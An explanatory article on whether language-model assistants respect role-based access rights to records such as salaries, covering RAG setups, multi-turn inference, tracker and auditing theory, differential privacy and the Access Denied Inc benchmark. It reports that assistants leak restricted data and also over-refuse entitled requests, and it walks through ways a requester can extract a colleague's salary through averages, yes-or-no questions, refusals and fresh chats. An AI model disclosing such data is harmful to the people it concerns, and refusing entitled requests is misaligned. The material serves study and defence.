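# Sensitivity awareness in language models: respecting access rights to sensitive data across a conversation

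## What it means for a language model to respect access rights

Sensitivity awareness is a language model's consistent adherence to given access rights, the rules that set who may see which data. Such a model shares information with the people entitled to it and withholds it from everyone else. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, introduced the term for assistants that answer employees' questions from company records. They had in mind products such as Joule, the software company SAP's human resources assistant, which lets an employee ask about salaries or travel expenses in ordinary language. The same problem arises in a hospital, or anywhere else one model reads records for people with different access rights.

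Their illustration has three employees. Alice supervises Bob and Mallory and may see all three salaries, while Bob and Mallory may each see only their own. Suppose Bob earns $60,000. The assistant should decline when Mallory asks what Bob earns, but answer $60,000 when Alice asks the same question in the same words. Ordinary safety training does little to prepare a model for this, because the right reply depends on who is asking. *Permit* (2026) describes such training as teaching globally consistent norms, under which a request the model should refuse from Mallory is one it should also refuse from Alice.

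### How restricted data reaches the model

Bob's salary normally reaches the model in its input, along with the question, rather than through training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design for such assistants, a search step fetches documents that look relevant and adds them to the input, and the model uses them to write its answer.

Fazlija and colleagues imitated this arrangement in their test prompts. Each prompt contained the record of the employee in question and those of five others, with fields such as age, education, marital status, race, salary and supervisor. It also included the access rules and a line naming the requester, whose identity the system had verified. Under the rules, everyone may see their own data, and otherwise only HR and the employee's supervisor may see it. So when Mallory asks about Bob, the model's input contains both Bob's salary of 60,000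 and the rule against disclosing it to her.

A model cannot do this task without the identity line. According to *SudoBench*, a test of authorisation for AI agents, the software that runs current agents, such as OpenClaw, does not tell the model what its user has authority to do. Training cannot fix this, because the model still has no way to tell Alice from Mallory.

Restricted data can also come in through the conversation itself. A turn is one message to the model and its reply, and by default the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the application resends the whole conversation with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes that company's requests the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation on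 their own servers, but this mainly saves the programmer work. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input again with every new request, which is consistent with the model rereading it.

These earlier turns, supplied again, make up the conversation history. If the assistant told Alice Bob's salary in her first turn, the number is part of the input at her second turn and normally still at her tenth. Whether the fetched records stay there too depends on how the programmers built the application. Because the history is only text, an application can insert replies that the model never wrote, as Anthropic notes, and on recent Claude models it can add a new operator instruction partway through. An application can therefore easily tell the model mid-conversation that the requester or their rights have changed, but this does not determine what the model does with the older text.

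### Roles and permissions

Assigning access rights person by person becomes unmanageable in a large organisation. Role-based access control (RBAC) instead assigns permissions to roles, such as HR officer or supervisor, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. NIST, the US standards agency, credits a 1992 conference paper with the first formal model of RBAC and lists a 2012 standard as the current one.

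Fazlija and colleagues build on the version of role-based access control set out in Sandhu (1998), *Role-based Access Control*. It has a set of users $U$, a set of roles $R$ and a set of permissions $P$. The user assignments, $UA \subseteq U \times R$, record which users hold which roles, and the permission assignments, $PA \subseteq P \times R$, record which permissions go with which roles. A user may do something if at least one of their active roles carries the permission for it. If Bob moves to HR, an administrator changes Bob's role and can leave the permissions alone. All permissions are positive, so Mallory cannot see Bob's salary unless a permission allows it, and no explicit prohibition is needed. A permission can be very broad or as narrow as a single field of a single record.

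In a company of three, a role "employee" with the permission "read salaries" would let everyone read every salary. To prevent this, either the permission has to mean "read the salary of whoever is asking", or each person needs their own role. The second option is clumsier but makes counting easier. Alice then has a role with one permission that covers all three salaries, while Bob and Mallory each have a role with one permission that covers only their own salary.

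### Norms that nobody wrote down

An access rule captures only part of what people in a workplace expect of each other. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy meant to capture more. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes such a norm by five parameters, and omitting any of them makes the description ambiguous. They are the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because a law requires it.

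Nissenbaum distinguishes rules, which tend to be explicit and to come from an authority, from norms, which may be implicit, approximate or local and can change over time. One of her examples is that we do not ask coworkers, even friends, what they earn, a norm that can exist without being written in a handbook.

Alice's RBAC permission lets her look up Bob's salary whether she is preparing a pay review, is curious, or wants to mention it to Mallory over lunch. Most people in the company would accept the first reason and object to the last, because Alice was given access to manage Bob. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) formalised the comparison between RBAC and norms by writing norms in a logic that can express time. They point out that, compared with RBAC, norms focus on whom the information is about, how it travels, and what the people involved did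 before or will do afterwards.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, survey nine works on language models that use contextual integrity and criticize several for treating a breach of a regulation or policy as the same thing as a privacy violation. Their counterexample is a photograph of a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

By this standard, sensitivity awareness means complying with the given access rights, whether or not those rights are good. A model that faithfully applied an unethical policy would therefore qualify. The advantage of such a narrow standard is that anyone can check a reply against a written rule, which is hard to do with an unstated norm. Nissenbaum allows simplifications of this kind. In a hospital's access control system, for example, the setting limits which people and types of information can come up, and the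 designers may fix some parameters in advance as long as they keep checking that their assumptions hold.

Under both ideas, an assistant also fails if it refuses to tell Alice what Bob earns when she is entitled to know. Talk of "data protection" tends to obscure this kind of failure. For Nissenbaum, privacy means the appropriate flow of information and has little to do with secrecy as such.

### The four outcomes

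Fazlija and colleagues state their definition in terms of "sessions", each of which is a single exchange between a requester and the model. A session has a requester with a role and permissions, one requested datum $d$, and one output. The definition rests on two predicates:

- $\mathrm{auth}(d)$ is true if the session's permissions authorise access to $d$.
- $\mathrm{cont}(d)$ is true if the output contains $d$.

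A request is legitimate, written $\alpha$, if the requester really holds the role, the role really carries the permission, and $\mathrm{auth}(d)$ is true. A second condition, $\beta$, is true if the output contains no existing datum other than the requested one. Every session has exactly one of four outcomes. The table lists them in order of priority, so a session that counts as an error cannot also count as a leak.

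| Outcome | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The output breaks some other guideline (on format or offensive language, say) or contains made-up data | Alice asks for Bob's salary and gets 71,000, a figure found in no record |
| Leak | Not $\alpha$, and yet $\mathrm{cont}(d)$; or not $\beta$ | Mallory asks for Bob's salary and gets 60,000 |
| Over-refusal | $\alpha$, and yet not $\mathrm{cont}(d)$ | Alice asks for Bob's salary and the assistant declines |
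| Correct | Both $\alpha$ and $\mathrm{cont}(d)$, or neither | Alice asks for Mallory's salary and gets 52,000; Mallory asks for Alice's and the assistant declines |

A model is sensitivity-aware if it maximizes the number of correct sessions and minimizes the number of all others. This is more a goal to work toward than a threshold to meet. It also gives leaks and over-refusals equal weight, which few companies would do. The count depends on who asks, so a model that hands out everything gets a perfect score if all the questions come from Alice. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about requests from supervisors in general.

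The wording has some odd consequences. Because errors take priority, a badly formatted reply that gives Mallory Bob's true salary counts as an error and is left out of the leak count. Under condition $\beta$, if Alice asks for Bob's salary and gets both Bob's and Mallory's, the session is a leak, although Alice may see both. Read literally, $\beta$ even makes a reply that mentions Bob's job title along with his salary a leak, since the job title is also a datum in the records. For judging access rights, it makes more sense to reserve the word "leak" for the disclosure of restricted data, meaning data that the requester may not see.

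In another respect, the definition is too loose, because it treats an output as either containing a datum or not. "Bob earns a bit more than you do" does not contain the figure 60,000, but Mallory still learns something about Bob's salary from it. The 2026 paper by Fazlija and colleagues partly addresses this by treating the leak as a guessing game, in which an adversary who has no right to a datum queries the assistant and wins by naming the datum correctly. It makes no difference whether the assistant printed the number or only made it easy to work out.

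The word "sensitive" gets a formal meaning too. A datum is sensitive if at least one permission assignment does not authorise access to it, and its degree of sensitivity is the number of such assignments:

$$\deg(d) = |\{(r, p) \in PA : \neg\,\mathrm{auth}(d)\}|$$

With one role and one permission per person, Alice's salary has degree 2 because neither Bob's nor Mallory's assignment reaches it. Bob's salary has degree 1 because only Mallory's assignment fails to reach it, and Mallory's salary has degree 1 because only Bob's does. The degree reflects how tightly the company has restricted a datum, not how much harm its disclosure would do, and a role with a thousand holders counts once. The degree also depends on how the company divides up permissions. If the company splits Alice's permission into three, one for each salary, there are five assignments. Counting each role-permission pair separately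 then gives Alice's salary degree 4 and Bob's degree 3, although nobody's rights have changed.

### Why not just keep the documents away from the model?

Fazlija and colleagues give two main reasons why the alternative, filtering, is not enough. With filtering, the search step does not fetch documents that Mallory may not see.

One problem with controlling access by file is that a single file can contain information with different access rights. An HR document, for example, might contain job descriptions and office addresses that anyone may read, along with performance reports that each manager may read only for their own department. Blocking the whole document would deny a manager the public parts and the reports they have a right to see, while allowing it would give the model every other department's reports too.

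The other reason is inference. Suppose the software strips Bob's salary out of everything it fetches for Mallory, but leaves in a planning note that puts the average pay of Alice's two subordinates, Mallory and Bob, at 56,000. Mallory earns 52,000, so Bob must earn 60,000. Fazlija and colleagues note more generally that a model can combine harmless snippets from several documents to work out something that none of them states. The problem is much older than language models. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest lets slip at a party that the first person ever to confess to him had confessed to a murder. Another guest mentions having been that first person, so anyone who heard both remarks can infer that this guest confessed to a murder.

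Later papers add to the list. *Permit* points to malfunctions, such as a search step that retrieves the wrong material or a classifier that mislabels a record. *Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that controls at the search step cannot govern what the model does with the material it retrieves. It also faults existing work, including the sensitivity awareness benchmark, for treating access as a choice between answering and refusing, when the same documents could support a more or less detailed answer depending on the requester. For instance, Mallory might be given the pay band for Bob's job but not his exact salary.

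The argument from mixed files is a good one against filtering whole documents, but it is much weaker when the data sits in a table, because ordinary access controls can work on single fields. Fazlija and colleagues concede that such controls could in theory manage the structured records in their own test. If the database never releases Bob's salary to a search on Mallory's behalf, the model cannot copy it from a record, whatever Mallory types. The argument from inference is harder to answer, but it is not clearly a reason to rely on the model either, because a model that can work out Bob's salary from a planning note may still fail to recognise that it should withhold the result.

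Fazlija and colleagues want sensitivity awareness to "complement, not replace" other protections. They say a robust system should always include guardrails, secure authentication and proven access controls. Most of these are forms of external enforcement, meaning that ordinary software checks access before, around or after the model. They see the model itself as the weakest link in the chain and hope research can make it less weak.

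### One exchange or a whole conversation

"Session" has more than one meaning in this field. For Sandhu, a session starts when a user activates some of their roles and lasts until the user ends it, and the active roles can change along the way. Fazlija and colleagues took over Sandhu's notation but shrank the session to one question and one output. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps that narrower definition, but also uses the word for an entire conversation. For every query in the paper's guessing game, a search fetches documents, the model drafts an answer, and a guard applies the access rules for the requester's role. None of these steps takes earlier turns as input, although the adversary can remember the assistant's previous answers.

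This definition is good enough for a test made of separate questions, but it leaves much undecided in a conversation. RBAC does not resolve this, since Sandhu places control of sequences of operations outside its direct scope. Suppose Mallory asks four questions and the assistant handles each one correctly by the table above, but the four answers together reveal Bob's salary. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes this pattern, in which a model refuses a direct request but over many turns discloses related facts from which the answer can be inferred. The definition does not determine whether the conversation as a whole respects access rights. Or suppose Alice asks for Bob's salary, gets it, and lets Mallory take over the same chat. The salary is now in the chat history, and Mallory only has to ask what the last figure was.

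Scoring each session separately can also be misleading when a user repeats a request. If Mallory asks for Bob's salary in five sessions and the assistant declines in four, it scores 80 per cent. But Mallory still learns the salary, and later refusals can't undo the disclosure.

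## What theory says about leaks across several answers

A requester can learn restricted data from an assistant that handles each question correctly. Suppose Bob is on a team of five, and the company lets every employee see the average pay of any group of four or more people. Mallory, who is not on the team, asks for its average and gets 80,000, then asks for the average without Bob and gets 78,000. All five salaries add up to 5 × 80,000 = 400,000, and the other four salaries add up to 4 × 78,000 = 312,000, so Bob earns 88,000. Mallory had a right to both averages, and both sessions are correct under the definition for single exchanges.

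A requester can also work out a salary by asking yes-or-no questions. In Fazlija and colleagues' benchmark, salaries run from 35,000 to 200,000 dollars, which leaves 166 possible values in whole thousands. If Mallory asks whether Bob earns more than 117,000, either answer eliminates half of them. Seven more questions of this kind are enough to narrow the remaining 83 values to one. Mallory then knows that Bob earns 88,000, although none of the eight replies contains that figure. Read literally, the definition counts all eight sessions as correct. Finding the salary to the exact dollar would take 18 questions. The benchmark draws its salaries from a bell curve around 80,000 with a standard deviation of 15,000, so a requester who knew this would need only about six questions on average to find the nearest thousand.

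A stricter test of single replies could catch the yes-or-no questions, since each answer narrows down Bob's salary. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of AI assistants, goes some way towards this by counting a leak whenever the recipient can infer a sensitive attribute from a reply, whether or not the reply states it. The averages are harder to catch by checking one reply at a time, because neither average reveals much about Bob's salary without the other.

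### A requirement for the whole transcript

The requirement makes more sense when applied to the transcript, meaning all the questions and replies so far. The requester must not be able to infer restricted data by combining the transcript with what they already knew.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, proposed much the same thing for databases. In their model, the set UNKNOWN contains data the user is not allowed to know, and the set KNOWN contains data the user already knows, perhaps from earlier queries. Each answer can enlarge KNOWN, and security fails once the two sets overlap. They pointed out that the access control mechanisms of the time kept no history of the information they had already given out. Basic RBAC keeps none either. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, distinguish access controls, which regulate which data a user may read, from inference controls,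 which stop a questioner from deducing confidential data from a series of statistical queries. The single-exchange definition of sensitivity awareness is mostly about access control.

Whether the transcript requirement is met depends on what the user already knows, which the assistant cannot check. If Bob's four teammates have told Mallory what they earn, she can work out Bob's salary from the team average alone. Dobkin and colleagues include the user's prior knowledge in the problem, but in practice a company would have to guess it.

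The requirement can also be impossible to meet. Mallory is entitled to both averages, but once she has the first, the assistant must either over-refuse by withholding the second or disclose Bob's salary by providing it. No improvement to the model can fix this, because the problem is in the access rights. The company has to withdraw one of the permissions or accept that Bob's salary is not really restricted.

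### Why a minimum group size does not help

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that raising the minimum group size rarely helps. The paper covers databases that report only statistics, such as counts and sums, and refuse questions about groups that are too small. Such a database also has to refuse questions about groups that are too large, or a questioner could work out a small group's figures by subtracting everyone else's from the total.

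Their example is a college database with records on twelve people, which answers queries only about groups of two to ten. A questioner who knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor wants to find her salary. The database rejects a query for the total salary of female computer science professors, because Dodd is the only one. But it does give counts for all women (five) and for women who are not computer science professors (four), which confirms that the description fits only Dodd. It also gives the total salaries of these two groups, 90,000 and 75,000 dollars. Subtracting one from the other, as in Bob's case, shows that Dodd earns 15,000 dollars.

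With this method, the questioner needs a new pair of groups for every target. The "general tracker" removes that inconvenience. If the database holds $n$ people and the minimum group size is $k$, a general tracker is any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n - 2k$ members. Write $q(C)$ for the total over a group $C$ that is too small to ask about, and $\bar{T}$ for everyone outside $T$. Then

$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - q(\text{everyone}),$$

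and the questioner gets the last term by adding $q(T)$ and $q(\bar{T})$. In the college, $T$ can be the seven men. The men and Dodd together earn 119,000, the women, Dodd included, earn 90,000, and everyone together earns 194,000. So Dodd earns 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000. This works because the first two totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. The same $T$ then serves for every other person on file.

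A database with at least $4k$ people has a general tracker whenever those people fall into at least $2k + 1$ distinguishable classes. Denning and colleagues argue that almost all databases have one, and that finding it is usually easy. Very severe size limits would make the database useless for statistics and still not secure the records. They concluded that complete secrecy is incompatible with exact statistics on arbitrary groups, a conflict that Mallory's two averages illustrate on a small scale.

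An assistant that totals salaries on request would answer the same questions in plain English, with no formal query language needed. "What do the women in the college earn altogether?" sounds like an ordinary payroll question.

Dobkin and colleagues did find conditions under which limits work. Suppose every question asks for the sum over exactly $k$ people, any two questions share at most $r$ people, and the requester knows $l$ of the values beforehand. To work out one more value, the requester then needs at least

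$$1 + \frac{k - (l + 1)}{r}$$

questions. With groups of ten, an overlap of at most two and no prior knowledge, this comes to 5.5, so five questions are not enough to pin down anyone's salary. The catch is that the system has to remember the earlier questions, both to count them and to check the overlap.

### Access rules with a memory

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised an access rule in which what users may see depends on what they have already seen. It applies to financial analysts whose firm advises competing companies. An analyst who has read nothing yet may open the files of Oil Company A or Oil Company B. Once the analyst has opened A's files, B's are off limits because the two companies compete, but a bank's files are still available. To enforce this rule, the computer has to record who has accessed what.

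This memory has to be kept for each person. Brewer and Nash warn that if the rule applied to each combination of user and program, a user could get both companies' files by opening them in different programs. Starting a new chat with an assistant could have the same effect. Mallory can ask for the team average on Monday and for the average without Bob in a new chat on Tuesday, and the model's input on Tuesday might not include anything from Monday. The model cannot protect Bob from this, however well it handles its conversation history, unless the application supplies Mallory's earlier conversations or keeps track of them itself.

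A Chinese Wall around Bob's salary would let Mallory have either average but not both. This rule is hard to generalise. With a minimum group size of four, a team of five allows six averages, one for the whole team and five that each leave out one person. If the company forbids anyone to combine the team average with any of the others, Mallory can still ask for the other five. Each person appears in four of them, so if she adds up the five groups' totals and divides by four, she gets the team's total and can then work out all five salaries. Brewer and Nash's policy lets analysts compare competitors using disguised data, but they set inference aside and assume that the disguise works.

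### When a refusal gives the answer away

Query auditing does deal with inference. An auditor checks each new question together with the earlier questions and answers, and refuses if the new answer would let the user infer sensitive data from the answers combined. The auditor would give Mallory the first average and refuse her the second.

A refusal can also reveal information. *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov's university lecture on a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, gives an example with three secret numbers. The requester asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. If the largest were 7, the auditor could have answered safely, because the requester would not know which of the three it was. The answer would reveal a number only if the largest were 5, since then all three must be 5. So the requester learns all three numbers from the refusal.

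In a second example from the lecture, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn any of them to within 1. The auditor first refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, which reveals that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then discloses that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

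Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, says that earlier work had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data. The 2005 paper proposes a "simulatable" auditor, which decides whether to refuse based on the questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the data. The requester could have predicted its decision and so learns nothing from it. However, such an auditor refuses more often. After giving out a sum of 15, it must always refuse to name the largest number, because that number might be 5. Later work, such as *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), extended auditing with this protection to mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other statistics.

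An ordinary access-rights refusal doesn't leak information this way. If the assistant refuses to tell Mallory Bob's salary whatever the figure is, she learns nothing about it. But a refusal that depends on the record's contents can reveal them. If Mallory asks about her colleagues one by one, and the assistant answers "no" for those who have not had a formal warning but declines to discuss those who have, each refusal reveals a warning. A language model typically decides whether to refuse with the record already in its input, so nothing guarantees that its refusals are independent of the contents. Software can guarantee that independence by checking only the requester's role and the type of data before it fetches any record.

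### Counting leaks over several turns

There are two natural ways to count leaks in a conversation. Per-turn leakage is how much restricted data the assistant discloses in one given turn, and cumulative leakage is how much distinct restricted data it has disclosed by a given point. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), which studies ten-turn conversations, writes the two counts as $\ell_t$ and $C_t$. If $L_t$ is the set of restricted items disclosed at turn $t$, then

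$$\ell_t = |L_t|, \qquad C_t = |L_1 \cup L_2 \cup \dots \cup L_t|.$$

Suppose Mallory gets Bob's salary in turns 1 and 2, Alice's in turn 3, and only refusals after that. Per-turn leakage is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, while cumulative leakage is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. Cumulative leakage never falls, even when per-turn leakage returns to zero.

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* is about personal data that a model learned in training, so its detector ignores any item already in the model's input. A test of sensitivity awareness cannot use that rule, because Bob's salary is normally in the input. And if the detector detects only items stated in replies, neither count will include Mallory's two averages.

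### Repeated attempts

Even a small chance of a leak per turn can become a large one over a conversation. If the chance is $p$ in every turn and the turns are independent, the chance of getting through $T$ turns without a leak is $(1 - p)^T$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - p)^T.$$

With $p$ = 2 per cent, this gives 18 per cent over ten turns and 51 per cent over 35. A model that withholds restricted data in 98 per cent of single questions might therefore be much less safe in a long conversation.

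The formula's figure of 18 per cent over ten turns assumes that leaks are independent. Suppose instead that the model always discloses 2 per cent of the records and never discloses the others. Asking ten times about the same record then gains the requester nothing, and the chance of a leak stays at 2 per cent. At the other extreme, if no conversation contains more than one leak, the chances add up to 20 per cent. So a constant per-turn rate of 2 per cent is compatible with anything from 2 to 20 per cent over ten turns, and the formula's result is close to the top of that range.

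The leak rate may also change from one answer to the next. A model that has refused once may keep refusing, or a requester may learn from a refusal how to word the next request more effectively. Once the model has disclosed a salary, the figure is in the conversation history, and the model can easily repeat it.

Data from *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) allow a rough check of the formula. The experiment recorded when AI agents first disclosed a protected value across 970 runs. They had done so in 2 per cent of runs at the first turn and in 32 per cent by the twentieth. The table compares the observed shares, calculated from the paper's counts of first disclosures, with the formula's predictions for $p$ = 2 per cent.

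| By turn | Runs with a disclosure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 21% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 25% | 18% |
| 20 | 32% | 33% |

The formula is almost exactly right at turn 20, but this looks like luck, because it is badly wrong at earlier turns. Of the 311 first disclosures, 188 came in turns 1 to 3. When the agents were asked to confirm something, they disclosed the value 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 per cent for the other kinds of turn, so no single $p$ describes them all.

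*Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, found a similar pattern over six turns. For almost every model that held the private data, per-turn leakage was highest in the first or second turn and then declined. In that experiment, applying the formula with $p$ measured in the first turn would usually overestimate the risk from later turns.

Independence is more plausible when the requester starts a new chat for each attempt, since the model then sees no earlier refusals. *Loose Lips* reports that, under otherwise identical settings, the attributes that leaked in the first round of one-turn and six-turn runs overlapped by only 10 per cent. This suggests that what leaks depends a good deal on chance, which would favour a requester who keeps trying, but the evidence is weak because the runs differed in length.

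### The privacy game

With Dobkin's sets, a value is either known or unknown. After seven yes-or-no answers, Mallory may have narrowed Bob's salary to two possibilities, but it still counts as unknown. The guessing game in the 2026 paper by Fazlija and colleagues allows for degrees of knowledge. The target is a random employee from the records that the search step can reach, and a coin flip decides whether the employee's sensitive value stays in the records or is blanked out. The adversary receives the employee's non-sensitive data, questions the assistant and then guesses the value.

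The coin has no part in deciding who wins, and the examples below assume that the record is intact. If the sensitive value has $G$ possible values, the adversary's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1/G}{1 - 1/G}.$$

An adversary who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

If all 166 salaries are equally likely, the chance of a correct guess in the yes-or-no example is 2/166 after one answer, 4/166 after two, and so on. The advantage after $t$ answers is therefore $(2^t - 1)/165$ for $t$ up to seven. It is 0.006 after the first answer, 0.09 after the fourth, 0.77 after the seventh and 1 after the eighth. Someone who looked only at the first reply could reasonably conclude that it disclosed almost nothing.

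Fazlija and colleagues prove a lower bound on the advantage. Write $\varphi$ for the non-sensitive data that the adversary holds and $\pi$ for the sensitive value. There is always an adversary with

$$\mathrm{Adv} \geq \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\left[\max_{v} \Pr(\pi = v \mid \varphi)\right] - 1/G}{1 - 1/G}.$$

In the proof, the adversary guesses the most common value among people who match what the adversary knows about the employee. Suppose there are four salary bands and the adversary knows everyone's job title. For half the staff, 90 per cent of people with the same title are in one band, and for the other half, the largest band holds 50 per cent. The best guess is then right 70 per cent of the time on average, so the advantage is (0.7 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.6.

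This adversary never needed to ask the assistant anything, so an advantage of 0.6 is not evidence of a leak. Anyone who uses the measure has to subtract what the adversary could have guessed anyway. *InferPriv* does this in its experiments by running a control in which the assistant has no sensitive memories and subtracting the rate at which recipients still infer the attribute.

Fazlija and colleagues describe the lower bound as the unavoidable effect of public knowledge. In a conversation, this is less clear, because the assistant may be supplying that knowledge. Mallory might ask for Bob's job title, then his length of service, then his team. If she has a right to all of this, every answer is correct, but $\varphi$ grows with each one. The average chance that her best guess is right cannot fall as $\varphi$ grows, and it will often rise. If it rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the advantage rises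 from 0.6 to 0.8. Whether this counts as a leak depends on how strictly we read "infer". A company that objects to it would have to restrict job titles and lengths of service as well, at least in combination.

### Differential privacy

There is also an upper bound, based on differential privacy. This is a guarantee about a randomised procedure $M$ that takes a set of data and produces an output. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and for every set $O$ of possible outputs,

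$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with Bob's record as with some other record in its place. Anyone who sees the output therefore learns only a limited amount about Bob. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small probability of failure. Designers usually provide the guarantee by adding random noise. When they apply it to a language model, the procedure is training, the data set is the training data and the output is the finished model.

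Fazlija and colleagues argue that if training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, then for every adversary

$$\mathrm{Adv} \leq \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 0.46. It falls to 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rises to 0.99 for $\varepsilon = 5$, where it guarantees very little.

In the example with four salary bands, an adversary who knows only job titles has an advantage of 0.6, but the upper bound for $\varepsilon = 1$ is 0.46. The paper seems to measure advantage in two ways, which would explain the discrepancy. The lower bound uses the advantage over guessing one of the $G$ values at random. The upper bound comes from an older attack, attribute inference, for which the paper compares how often the adversary is right about people in the training data with how often they are right about people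 in general. This comparison cancels out whatever can be inferred from job titles. The two results are compatible if the upper bound limits only the advantage beyond such correlations, as the paper's discussion suggests.

### Does private training protect a record in the prompt?

The bound does not cover data that reaches the model through the prompt, and this is a more serious problem than the two baselines. If a model's training data contains nothing about the company's employees, changing Bob's record makes no difference to the model. For his record, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are therefore both 0, and so is the bound on the adversary's advantage. But if the search step then puts Bob's salary in the prompt and the model repeats it to Mallory, her advantage is 1.

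The argument fails because the proof of the upper bound compares models trained on two neighbouring training sets, while the target in the game comes from the records that the search step can reach. The proof is right that a guard which only filters the model's answers cannot make the adversary's task easier, but this does not help if the unfiltered answer contains the salary and the guard lets it through. Private training is still useful to a company that trains a model on its own personnel files, because those records could otherwise appear in replies. It does not protect records that the model reads when a question is asked.

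Fazlija and colleagues also sketch a version of differential privacy that takes access rights into account. Two users with the same rights to a datum should get nearly the same output. The formula guarantees equal treatment but not secrecy, since an assistant that told everyone in the company Bob's salary would satisfy it. Protecting Bob requires comparing possible salaries rather than users, so that Mallory gets nearly the same replies whether Bob earns 60,000 or 88,000.

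The strictest version of that condition, with $\varepsilon = 0$, holds if the model receives nothing that depends on Bob's salary when Mallory is asking. But then she cannot have the team average, because it depends on his salary. To keep giving out averages, the company can make each answer differentially private with respect to the salary records. That leaves the question of how much the answers reveal together over several turns.

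Privacy losses add up across answers. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its answers, each given the earlier ones. If every answer is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, replacing Bob's record changes each factor by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the product of $T$ factors by at most $e^{T\varepsilon}$. The whole transcript is therefore $T\varepsilon$-differentially private, even if Mallory chooses each question based on the previous answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per answer, the upper bound is 0.05 after one answer, 0.46 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. More refined theorems show that the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of $T$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, if a small $\delta$ is allowed. Either way, the company has to set a privacy budget for each requester across all their chats and stop answering when it runs out. If Mallory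 and a friend might pool their answers, they need to share a budget.

For small teams, the noise makes this impractical. If salaries range from 35,000 to 200,000 dollars, replacing one can shift the average of five people by up to 33,000. The standard method for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ then adds noise with an average size of 33,000/0.1 = 330,000 dollars, which makes the answer worthless. For a company of 5,000 people, the noise would average about 330 dollars, which few people would mind. Noise also doesn't help when Alice asks for the salary of someone she supervises, because she is entitled to the exact figure.

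## Tests that ask one question at a time

Most of the early evidence on sensitivity awareness comes from tests that give a model one request at a time, without conversation history, and grade each reply. These tests can't detect leaks that build up over several answers, but they do check whether a model follows an access rule at all when its input contains the rule, the data and the requester's identity.

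### The design of Access Denied Inc

Fazlija and colleagues built their benchmark around a fictitious company, Access Denied Inc, with 45,233 employees. They took details such as age, education and marital status from Adult, a widely used set of US census records, and invented the salaries, departments and supervisors. They assigned names at random so a model couldn't infer someone's gender or likely salary from their name.

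They used these records to generate three questionnaires of 3,500 questions each. The questions are short and formulaic ("How much does Bob earn?", "What is my department?") and concern six attributes: name, age, marital status, salary, department and supervisor. Two special scenarios cover supervisors asking about people they supervise and requesters lying about who they are.

Each prompt contains six employees' records, a line with the requester's verified identity, and the rule that only the employee, their supervisor and HR may see a record. The model can reason in writing first, but must put its final answer in double curly brackets. The answer must be either only the requested datum or the fixed sentence "I cannot disclose that information."

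A program grades each answer by comparing it with the expected text, so grading takes little human work. Only 2 of GPT-4o's 10,500 answers would have needed a human grader, compared with 741 for Llama 3.2, the smallest model.

The design isolates rule-following well because there is no search step that could fetch the wrong record, the data are clean, and the model can't have memorised the invented salaries in training. If the model reveals Bob's salary to Mallory, it has therefore failed to follow the access rules.

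### Scores from 2025

The models in the first study are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Correct overall | Authorised requests answered correctly | Authorised requests refused | Unauthorised requests that led to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 80.5 | 95.5 | 3.1 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 83.9 | 13.6 | 37.6 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 64.6 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 55.0 |
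| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.8 | 97.5 | 2.0 | 74.7 |
| Phi-4 | 59.4 | 84.3 | 6.6 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.0 | 57.3 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1 | 48.1 | 28.9 | 71.5 |

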